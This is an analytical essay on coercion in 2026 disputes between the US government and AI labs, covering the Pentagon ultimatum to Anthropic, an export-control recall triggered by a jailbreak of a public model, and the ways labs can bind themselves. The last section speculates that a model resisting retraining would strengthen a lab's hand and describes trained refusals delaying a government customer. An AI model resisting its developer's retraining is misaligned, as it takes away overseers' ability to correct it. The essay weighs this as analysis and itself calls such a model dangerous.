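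That evening OpenAI's chief executive announced an agreement that he said prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute concludes that the government gave OpenAI the protections it had just denied Anthropic. But in a leaked internal memo, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." If he was right, the Pentagon's demand had not changed, and OpenAI had only described it in more favorable terms.

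There is better evidence that the officials were not acting together. Trump banned Anthropic from the whole government more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline and wrote that it "will not do business with them again." If Anthropic had signed at 4:30 that afternoon, Michael would presumably have been satisfied, and perhaps Hegseth, but the company would still have needed the president to reverse himself. Hegseth had already called his decision final when Michael wrote in a March 4 email that he thought a deal was "very close." Michael added that he hoped the new wording would work because he was "running out of time," which suggests that someone else controlled the schedule.

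### An example with two threats

This example uses invented numbers to show how a contradiction can affect a lab's choice. Suppose the lab would lose 30 by complying. If it refuses, it expects a 0.2 chance of compulsion, a 0.5 chance of exclusion, and a 0.3 chance that nothing happens. Under compulsion it would lose 50, which is the same 30 plus another 20 from the fight and the disruption. Under exclusion it would lose 60.

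By refusing, the lab therefore loses 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 60, or 40 on average. If the government takes no further action after the lab complies, the lab loses only 30 by complying, so it signs. But suppose the lab thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the government will exclude it even after it signs. Then it expects to lose 30 + 0.25 × 60, or 45, by complying, so it refuses. The lab refuses whenever it thinks the chance of exclusion after signing is above one in six.

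The table adds two cases in which the government threatens only exclusion.

| Illustrative case | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threats, and complying ends the matter | 40 | 30 | Comply |
| Both threats, with a 0.25 chance of exclusion after complying | 40 | 45 | Refuse |
| Exclusion only, at a 0.7 chance | 42 | 30 | Comply |
| Exclusion only, at a 0.5 chance | 30 | 30 | Indifferent |

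Contradictory threats make each other less believable. The government cannot both force a lab to supply a model and ban that model, so the more the lab expects one, the less it can expect the other. Suppose the lab would put the chance of exclusion at 0.7 if that were the only threat. If the government also threatens compulsion, 0.2 of that probability shifts to compulsion, which is slightly milder, and the ultimatum weakens a little because the lab's average loss from refusing falls from 42 to 40.

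The weaker assurance does far more damage, raising the cost of complying by 15. In the earlier example of a harsher punishment, disbelief in the threat mattered most because the lab came to expect no punishment at all. Here, a lab that stops believing in compulsion may expect exclusion instead, but nothing similar offsets its doubt that signing will protect it.

Contradictory threats give a lab reason to doubt that complying will settle the dispute. Signing on February 27 would have removed the two usage restrictions, but it would not have made the company more trustworthy to officials who suspected it of sabotage. The product would also have remained essential, so the government would have had the same motive to demand something else. Signing would have settled the dispute only if the restrictions themselves were the danger, and the government did not consistently say that they were.

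We don't know how likely Anthropic thought each punishment was, but there are estimates from traders. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, by thezvi, reports that before the deadline prediction markets put the chance that Anthropic would comply at 14 percent, the chance of a designation at 16 percent and the chance of a DPA order at 23 percent. If compliance would have prevented both punishments, and the government would not have used both, those figures imply a 45 percent chance that a refusal would bring one of them. Traders thus doubted each threat, and thought the designation, which Hegseth carried out, was less likely than the DPA order. They may have doubted the threats for legal reasons as much as because the threats contradicted each other.

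### Contradictions as evidence

A contradiction that barely changes a lab's expectations in February can still help the lab in court in August. American agencies usually have to give their real reasons for a decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation did not match the record of how officials decided. Judge Lin relied on that case. In March she had already written that the reasons given for the designation looked "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, 2026), and in August she found that the fuller record supported this.

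She cited the DPA threat as part of her evidence, writing that it meant Hegseth had been willing to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before he declared it a danger. She found Michael's "very close" email "wholly inconsistent" with his finding two days earlier that the company was hostile. The paperwork also seemed to have been prepared after the decision. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post. The other documents supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit, except for a vendor's report of February 26, which came two days after the ultimatum and contained no evidence of the supposed risks.

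The government's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from Michael's email. They argued that if officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking, they would have stopped negotiating once the company went public. Lin replied that the government had been punishing the company in public while private negotiations were going fairly well. She thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had made an example of the company. Her reading fits the dates better, though the emails would look much the same if Michael had not known what Hegseth and Trump were about to do.

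Lin based her decision mainly on the officials' own words about Anthropic, not on the contradiction, and she noted that she would have reached the same result without the email. If the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as the appeals court in Washington found, the DPA threat is unremarkable, since it was another way to get the same term.

### The case for a menu

Ball's objection is strongest against a plan to impose the designation and use the DPA at the same time, and Hegseth never announced such a plan. In the account the court accepted, he threatened the designation and raised the DPA as an alternative. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* likewise described the possible consequences as "some mix of" cancellation, a DPA order and a designation.

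Threats made as alternatives can rest on different premises. A buyer whose seller backs out can sue to force delivery, or can cancel and seek damages for having to buy elsewhere. Lawyers routinely ask for both in the same complaint, knowing that the court will grant only one, and no one takes this to mean that the buyer thinks the goods are both irreplaceable and unwanted.

Threatening both exclusion and compulsion can also remove a lab's best reason for holding out. Anthropic had grounds to think that the Pentagon could not manage without Claude. If so, exclusion was an empty threat, but compulsion was not. If the Pentagon could manage without Claude, exclusion was believable and the company had little leverage. The company therefore had something to fear in either case. In the example, a 0.5 chance of exclusion leaves the lab indifferent between signing and refusing. If the added 0.2 chance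 of compulsion covers cases in which the government would otherwise have done nothing, the expected loss from refusing rises to 40 and the lab signs.

Trump's post combined the two remedies without contradiction by threatening to make Anthropic help for six months, after which the government would drop the company. The division between Michael and Hegseth can also look like a negotiating tactic, since negotiators have long sent one colleague to frighten the other side and another to offer a way out.

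These are good arguments, and they refute the claim that the ultimatum was nonsense, but they don't make the assurance that complying would end the threats any more credible. Making several threats at once works if the target knows that one act will end them all, and a friendly negotiator is useful only if he can stop the unfriendly one. On February 27, Michael apparently could not stop Hegseth, and neither of them had any visible way to stop the president.

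### Does it help to seem mad?

A government might accept some incoherence to look dangerous. Ellsberg listed seeming irrational as one way to make a threat believable, and Richard Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would think him capable of anything. Political scientists call this the madman theory.

Roseanne McManus measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared how those leaders fared in disputes. A strong reputation for madness was associated with more challenges from other states and sometimes with worse results in a crisis, though a slight one could help in some circumstances. *Crazy Like a Fox*, a summary of her research, explains that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but makes it harder for the leader to commit to peace, so adversaries see less point in giving way. In the notation used earlier, perceived madness raises not only p but also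 q, the chance of punishment after complying.

McManus also used case studies of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi to distinguish kinds of apparent madness. A leader may calculate sensibly but have extreme desires, or may not seem to weigh consequences at all, and either trait may show on one issue or on every issue. She argues that the most useful reputation is for caring to an extreme degree about one issue. Hegseth's insistence that no supplier would ever hold a veto fits that description fairly well, and probably helped him. Threatening both to commandeer a product and to ban it suggests a leader who has not thought about the consequences, which is a less useful reputation.

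Other research offers somewhat more support for the theory. Five survey experiments found that perceived madness gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but hurts the leader politically at home. Another analysis, using McManus's measure, links strong reputations for madness to nonaggression pacts, perhaps because worried neighbors want a written commitment.

All of this work is about national leaders in military disputes, and it may not apply to a procurement dispute. Leaders who get into many confrontations are also more likely to be called mad, so their reputation may partly result from the confrontations rather than cause them. A department may also contradict itself just because its officials disagree, which is a much more common problem for a company than dealing with a mad leader.

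Frightening a company also doesn't guarantee that it will do what the government asked. R Street Institute expects AI companies to respond by spending time and money on building relationships with politicians. That makes sense if companies can't predict what will be punished, because an official's goodwill then protects them better than any contract term. These relationships would give officials influence, but not necessarily the usage rights that Hegseth wanted.

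### What one refusal can show

Only the contradictions Amodei knew about by February 26, when he published Anthropic's refusal, could have influenced it. By then he knew about the two threats and had pointed out that they conflicted. He could not have known that Trump would act before the deadline, that Michael and Hegseth would work toward different outcomes the next day, or that the Pentagon would use Claude in a war after banning it. Those later inconsistencies mattered in court, and they matter to any lab that faces a future ultimatum.

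The contradiction between the two threats could have contributed to Anthropic's refusal. Amodei in effect denied this, writing that "regardless" of the contradiction, the threats did not change Anthropic's position. A company that wanted to look firm would have written the same thing, so his statement is weak evidence. Anthropic's conduct is more informative. It had kept the same two restrictions since the fall while giving up most of the others, and it was already insisting on them before anyone threatened it with either punishment.

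If Anthropic valued the restrictions highly enough, even a threat without contradictions would have failed. Suppose that complying in the example meant a loss of 80 instead of 30. Even if the government had dropped all talk of the DPA, made exclusion certain and given a perfect assurance, Anthropic would still have refused, because refusing meant a loss of only 60. The contradiction could have changed the outcome only if Anthropic was close to signing, and nothing it did in February suggests that it was.

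## Why a lab may refuse a threat it believes

In the earlier model, p is the chance of punishment after refusing and q is the chance of punishment after complying. A coercer that tries to raise p often raises q too. Whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise to stop if the lab complies less believable, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

Sometimes the trade-off is gradual. As a coercer grows stronger, it can more easily punish both defiant and compliant targets. At other times a single step, such as recruiting allies, means the coercer only partly controls the decision to punish. Governments seem to neglect the problem. Pauly counted threats and assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that US administrations have published since 1987, and found about thirteen times as many threats as assurances on average.

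Some coercers intend to punish a target even if it gives in. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even once the crew's release was secure, as a warning to other hostage-takers. A lab has the same worry if officials seem keen to make an example of it, as Judge Lin thought they were with Anthropic. But a coercer that would spare a compliant target can also struggle to convince the target of this, and most of Pauly's theory is about why.

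### Why targets expect to suffer anyway

One reason is that a coercer may attach several demands to the same punishment. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders believed that apartheid would keep them under sanctions whatever they did about the bomb. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own punishment, which the coercer can lift separately.

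Pentagon officials objected to more than Anthropic's usage restrictions. They also disliked "woke" AI, the company's public statements and its questions about the raid in Venezuela. Signing the contract would have settled only the dispute over usage restrictions, but a designation could punish Anthropic for all of these. Hegseth could have tied the designation in writing to the disputed clause and used the "model objectivity" benchmarks he had already ordered to address Claude's politics.

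A target may also face several coercers, some of whom want more than the one it is negotiating with. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York, and let the soldiers leave. France's Native allies, who had fought for plunder and had not agreed to those terms, attacked the retreating column. Pauly calls such parties spoilers. A coercer can manage them by buying them off, winning them over or keeping them out of the talks.

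A lab has many potential spoilers, since the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and other agencies can punish it separately. A president can overrule any of them, so he is the most dangerous spoiler but also the person best able to offer an assurance. After Trump's ban in February, neither Michael nor Hegseth could offer one.

Congress could write a lab's exclusion into law, much as it restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia in 2017. An official bargaining with the lab could then do little to reverse the exclusion. A later Congress or president could also reopen a settlement that everyone now in office supports.

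Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the coercer want to punish more. A suspect under interrogation has reason to admit only what the police can already prove. The police can overcome this reluctance by showing their evidence, so that the suspect knows a confession will reveal nothing new. Pauly calls this "sharing knowledge."

This fear depends largely on what a government asks of a lab. The Pentagon would have learned little about Claude if Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses". A lab that hands over its internal test results or a list of successful attacks on its safeguards may reveal that its model is more dangerous than officials had thought. They may then demand stricter limits, or pass the information to another agency that will. An agency that already has evidence of a flaw can reduce this fear by showing the lab that evidence before asking for more.

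Private targets also need assurance. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, describes the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which criminals locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. The threat was obviously real, since the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to think paying would unlock them. Some had backups or cared little about their files, so doubt was probably not the only reason so few paid.

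### Iraq's disappearing reasons to comply

The best evidence for the theory comes from Iraq, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings after the 2003 invasion. Pauly combines the recordings with memoirs by Iraqi scientists and a 2004 CIA review, which the agency carried out after it learned that the weapons it was looking for no longer existed.

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Painful economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. Saddam had most of the undeclared weapons secretly destroyed that year, along with records that could have proved their destruction. He and his advisers hoped that inspectors would find nothing, declare Iraq disarmed and leave.

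Iraq then admitted roughly what it thought the inspectors already knew. It acknowledged a uranium enrichment site and a nuclear weapons research site after inspectors produced evidence of them. In a meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread." France and Russia later favored lifting the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

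In May 1995 Saddam's advisers debated how much more to reveal. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programs, advised against admitting that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq acknowledged a biological program but denied having made biological weapons. On August 7 Kamil fled to Jordan, where he began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers.

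Within a week, an Iraqi official had listed what Kamil knew and which parts Iraq had not declared. The government then admitted all of it. Officials packed documents into boxes, drove them to a chicken farm that Kamil owned and hinted to inspectors that they should look there, so that he would be blamed for hiding them.

The admissions made Iraq's position worse. According to the CIA's later review, they revealed weapons work the UN had not suspected and convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed it that December.

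Pauly rates how credible Saddam found the threats and the assurances in each period:

| Period | Did Iraq make concessions? | Threat | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes | High | High |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1994 | No | High | Low |
| 1995 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1996–98 | No | High | Low |
| 2002 | Yes | Higher | Low |
| 2003 | No | Higher | Lower |

Since the threat was credible throughout the 1990s, it cannot explain why Iraq cooperated in some of those years and not in others. The assurance ratings fit much better, but they are the judgments of one scholar who knew how each episode had ended. Pauly concedes that the theory fails in 2002. Iraq let inspectors back in that year although it had little reason to expect relief, perhaps because it had no weapons left to give up.

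A simpler explanation for the 1995 admissions is that Iraq had little to lose by admitting secrets Kamil knew once he had defected. From 1998 the United States openly wanted Saddam gone, and no assurance can make a ruler accept that demand. The strongest evidence for the dilemma therefore comes from the years in between, when Saddam and his advisers can be heard looking for a way to end the sanctions and gradually concluding that there was none.

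The remedies worked in Libya. In 1998 its opponents separated the demands over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, which UN sanctions covered, from American demands over its weapons programs. During secret talks in 2003, Washington and London kept potential spoilers out and showed the Libyans how much American and British intelligence already knew. By Pauly's account, Muammar Qaddafi was nearly ready to agree to give up his nuclear program before American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and the pictures of the capture made him hesitate until his coercers reassured him. This contradicts the popular story that he gave up the program because he saw what happened to Saddam.

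Qaddafi gave up the program that December. The assurance had been credible enough to produce an agreement, but it did not last. In 2011 American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Any government that later received a similar promise could take his fate into account.

### Why giving in to a strong power is risky

Cebul and colleagues trace much of the problem to power. A strong country's threats are easier to believe because it is more likely to win a fight. But its strength also lets it make more demands later, so its promise to stop at this one is harder to believe. They argue that a strong country can make up for this by earning a reputation for restraint, which means keeping its agreements and leaving alone those who have complied.

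They tested this in March 2018 with an online experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. China threatened to harass American forces in the region if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

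Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35 points, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. A government that worries about seeming soft can apparently become more trustworthy without looking weaker.

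Greater power made participants more willing to give in overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues reconcile this with the dilemma by pointing out that the typical participant had thought China about as likely as not to act on its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more convincing. The US government already looks overwhelmingly strong to a lab, so more power would probably add less to p while still adding to q. The study also asked ordinary citizens about an imaginary crisis, and executives with lawyers and shareholders might reason differently.

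Sechser had explained the weakness of strong coercers somewhat differently in a 2010 article, "Goliath's Curse". As Cebul and colleagues summarize his argument, a weak target resists a strong coercer to build a reputation for toughness, which may discourage later demands. Fighting a losing war can therefore be rational even when the threat is completely credible. In a 2016 follow-up, Sechser found that targets resisted more when the coercer was nearby, had been aggressive toward them before or could easily send forces abroad, all of which make another demand more likely.

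Suppose a lab would lose 30 by accepting a demand and 50 on average by refusing. It should accept if no further demands would follow. But if accepting creates a 0.8 chance of a second demand of the same size, which the lab would also accept, its expected loss from accepting is 30 + 0.8 × 30, or 54. The lab should then refuse, provided that refusing would discourage the second demand.

Cebul and colleagues doubt that proviso. In their view, a target refuses because it thinks further demands will come whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has for now. For a lab, the effect of refusing may depend on who is watching. Several agencies and foreign governments might want concessions from it, and some of them could learn from a refusal, but an official already determined to get more probably won't.

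The explanations also suggest different remedies. Sechser proposes that strong coercers offer weak targets side payments, such as a larger contract. Pauly objects that a payment doesn't reduce the target's suspicions. A good record would help more, but the experience of the law firms that settled with Trump shows that the US government's record with companies is mixed.

### The June order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

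Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and the two sides disagree about what happened. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

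At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice," the company needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times (2026). He was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

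The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic obeyed, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a "misunderstanding" and objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

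Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and the two sides then talked daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in the talks. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

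Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for research.

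### Why June ended differently

In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions that the company considered matters of safety and principle. In June Commerce wanted stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had already been arguing for. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models for cybersecurity and other risks. On June 12 Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, but in the same statement it supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases.

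This difference probably mattered most, because a target that loses little by complying can accept a weak assurance that it won't be punished anyway. Suppose a lab is certain to be punished if it refuses, and would lose 100 from the punishment. If it loses 5 by complying, it should comply unless it thinks the chance of being punished anyway is at least 95 percent. If it loses 80 by complying, it should refuse once it thinks that chance is above 20 percent.

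The punishment was also already in force in June. In February Anthropic had to guess whether Hegseth would act, but by the evening of June 12 its best product was offline and some of its researchers could not use it. Anthropic lost revenue every day the dispute continued. It could have sued, but courts rarely interfere with export controls, so negotiating was likely to be quicker.

How Anthropic could end the dispute was less clear at first than it looks in hindsight. Lutnick's letter did not specify the security concern or what would resolve it, and the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The talks turned the concern into a technical problem that engineers could solve. The partial release on June 26 then showed that cooperation brought relief, which Saddam had waited for but never got.

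The negotiations also avoided most of the problems that Pauly describes. Commerce had imposed the controls and could lift them. The White House and the Treasury were involved too, but neither seems to have pressed for a harsher outcome. The government already had Amazon's report, so Anthropic did not incriminate itself by discussing the flaw. The Pentagon's designation stayed in force throughout, but Commerce had not made it part of the bargain.

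### Other explanations for the settlement

The government may have been improvising. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the order as ad hoc, and notes that ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order setting up only voluntary oversight of new models. Dean Ball called the recall "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off allied countries from Anthropic's models. A June national security memorandum had directed officials to make sure that no company could disable AI that the American military relied on. A week later, the government made Anthropic disable its models for American allies.

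Officials gave Fox Business a different account, saying they had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order. That suggests some planning, although a voluntary framework does little to prepare a company for a recall. The request for a shutdown within 90 minutes and the letter's lack of detail fit improvisation better. If the government improvised, it deserves little credit for designing a good threat, but the clear terms that came out of the talks could still have helped end the dispute.

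Anthropic may also have been willing to do most of this without a threat. Pauly defines coercion as successful only if the target would otherwise have acted differently. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had doubled the staff working on Fable's safeguards in the month before its release. The company describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

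But Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the new classifier inconvenienced paying customers. It probably would not have inconvenienced them so quickly without the order. The threat therefore seems to have changed the speed and some details of Anthropic's policy more than its direction, which makes June a much weaker example of successful compellence than it appears from the dates.

The government may even have conceded more than Anthropic did. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had. It also reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, Commerce had little reason to recall the model, and Anthropic's promises let the department back down without embarrassment. However, this is Anthropic's account. Lutnick said that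 officials had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI gave way without a public order. On June 26, the day of the partial release, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI may have learned from what had just happened to Anthropic, or it may have seen a short delay as a favor that would do it little harm.

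The settlement also left the government free to punish Anthropic again, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. One commitment is to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, so Anthropic now has to supply information that could provoke another order. If Commerce responds to an honest report with another sudden recall, other labs will have a reason to report less. Commerce would start to build a reputation for restraint if it instead helped fix the problem and left the model available. In the China experiment, such a reputation made participants more willing to give way.

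## What a lab can commit itself to

If the Pentagon had been certain in February that Anthropic would refuse, it might have asked for less or made no demand. A lab can therefore benefit from making commitments, before anyone asks for a concession, that others can see it would be harmed by breaking.

Schelling's 1956 article "An Essay on Bargaining" explains how a buyer can gain by giving up his ability to raise his offer. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit does him no good, because any buyer would say so. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then even at $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001, which is more than it is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept. The bet doesn't work if the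 seller never hears about it, or if the buyer can quietly cancel it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how a state could credibly promise not to abuse powerful AI. They distinguish signals that work through costs from "foreclosure guarantees," which make the promise difficult or impossible to break. Nearly every commitment a lab can use to bind itself against a government works through costs, and someone can usually cancel it.

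| Commitment | Who can undo it | What the government can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public red lines | The lab's leaders, with another statement | The words, but not how much a reversal would hurt |
| Staff who would leave | The staff themselves | Letters and resignations, but not how many would really go |
| Contract terms | Both parties together, or the government alone by ending the contract | Everything |
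| Corporate structure | Directors, trustees or a large majority of shareholders | The outline, but not who would win an internal fight |
| Values trained into a model | The lab, by retraining it | How the model behaves in tests |
| Joint refusal | Any lab that signs | Public statements and each lab's private replies |
| A lawsuit | The lab, by settling | The public filings |

### Public red lines and staff

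Customers and employees can hold a lab to a red line it has stated publicly. Anthropic made it harder to back down when it said in a sworn declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that giving up its usage limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." An executive who later signed the Pentagon's terms would have to reconcile that decision with the declaration.

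This audience can see a lab sign a contract but not what the military does afterward. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published days before the February deadline, argues that a company has no practical way to check whether a customer is keeping to "lawful" uses inside classified systems. A red line therefore makes it harder for a lab to accept bad terms, but does little to stop violations that nobody outside the government learns about.

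Anthropic kept its red lines in February. Publicity had made them harder to abandon, but it probably also contributed to the punishment, since officials look weaker if they tolerate a public refusal.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This sunk-cost signal suggests that the company will lose money over a principle. But Washington shared that principle, so the signal is weak evidence that Anthropic would defy Washington.

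Staff who would quit are harder for a chief executive to overrule. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to explain why researchers have so much power. A few of them hold knowledge that nobody has written down. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich enough to leave. A government that replaces a lab's managers still cannot make the researchers do their best work. In the confrontation jhallard imagines, people first stop working late. Then three or four key researchers leave, and the resulting reorganizations slow the whole company.

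Staff have changed companies' decisions before. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the program with other companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days. Neither case shows whether staff could make a government back down, and the second shows that employees will not always side with the people who say they are protecting a lab's mission.

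Researchers' threat to leave is most useful when a government wants the next model, and it does not affect a model already running on the government's computers. The government can also weaken the threat, since many researchers depend on visas and officials decide who gets a security clearance. Over time, automation may weaken it more. jhallard contrasts a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. The second would be much easier to pressure, because governments know how to deal with executives. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, although nobody knows how soon it could replace the researchers whose judgment matters most.

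### Contracts and charters

A contract is the easiest commitment for a government to see, since its own lawyers help write it, but its strength depends heavily on the wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that allow "all lawful purposes" but forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control." If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some weapon, the restriction would seem to no longer cover it.

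OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes will not loosen it. One of the quoted sentences does cite the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but that sentence is about testing. Whether later changes could loosen the contract may soon matter, because *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5 to govern military and intelligence uses of AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive.

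On March 2, three days after reaching their deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened its surveillance terms by forbidding deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. Amodei had objected to this use of purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The added language covers only intentional surveillance, and officials and lawyers may disagree about what is intentional.

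OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but it would first have to detect the breach. It plans to run its models only in the cloud, operate its own safety filters and keep cleared employees involved, which it says will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no such technical control over Claude on classified systems. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it constrains the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did, though no public dispute has tested it.

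A lab could also bind itself through promises to its other customers. Schelling observed that a negotiator can refuse a concession more convincingly if he would have to give the same concession to everyone else. A lab might promise its commercial customers that nobody will get looser terms than they do, so that if it loosened its terms for the military, it would have to loosen them for those customers too. Anthropic could not make this argument, because its national security customers already had looser terms.

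Corporate structure determines who can overrule a chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That duty protects directors who turn down profitable work, but it doesn't require them to do so. They could also decide that helping the military serves the public purpose, much as OpenAI argues that the armed forces need strong AI models.

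Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. They could replace directors who gave in too easily. But Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted this structure in 2025 on conditions that include putting the company's mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. Two state governments therefore have some say if the federal government demands that OpenAI weaken its safety commitments.

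There is little evidence that these structures constrain labs. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board had full legal authority to fire Altman but still had to give way to the company's employees and investors. Amodei did not mention the trust in his refusal, and OpenAI did not mention the foundation in its account of its Pentagon agreement. An official trying to predict how a lab will respond to a government demand would probably learn more from its chief executive's history than from its charter.

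### Values trained into a model

A lab can train its model to refuse some requests, so a signed contract alone does not give the customer everything it wants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that explains how the model should behave and why. Under the constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

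The constitution is a weaker commitment than this suggests, because it also tells Claude to generally put safety first. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, since current models may have flawed values without knowing it. Claude may decline a task, but it should not resist retraining. A lab that yielded to a government could therefore train the refusals away without resistance from a model that followed the constitution. A model that resisted retraining would give Anthropic more bargaining power, but Anthropic had good reason to give that up, because a model that fought its own developer would be dangerous in any dispute. The constitution also covers only general-use models, and the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a separate set of models.

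Trained refusals can still delay a government. In jhallard's scenario, the Pentagon gets the contract terms it wants, then finds that the newest Claude refuses work that resembles targeting or domestic surveillance. The lab replies that no equally capable model without the refusals exists, and that nobody can specify exactly how to build one. The government eventually gets its model, but it arrives late and the staff who deliver it are demoralized.

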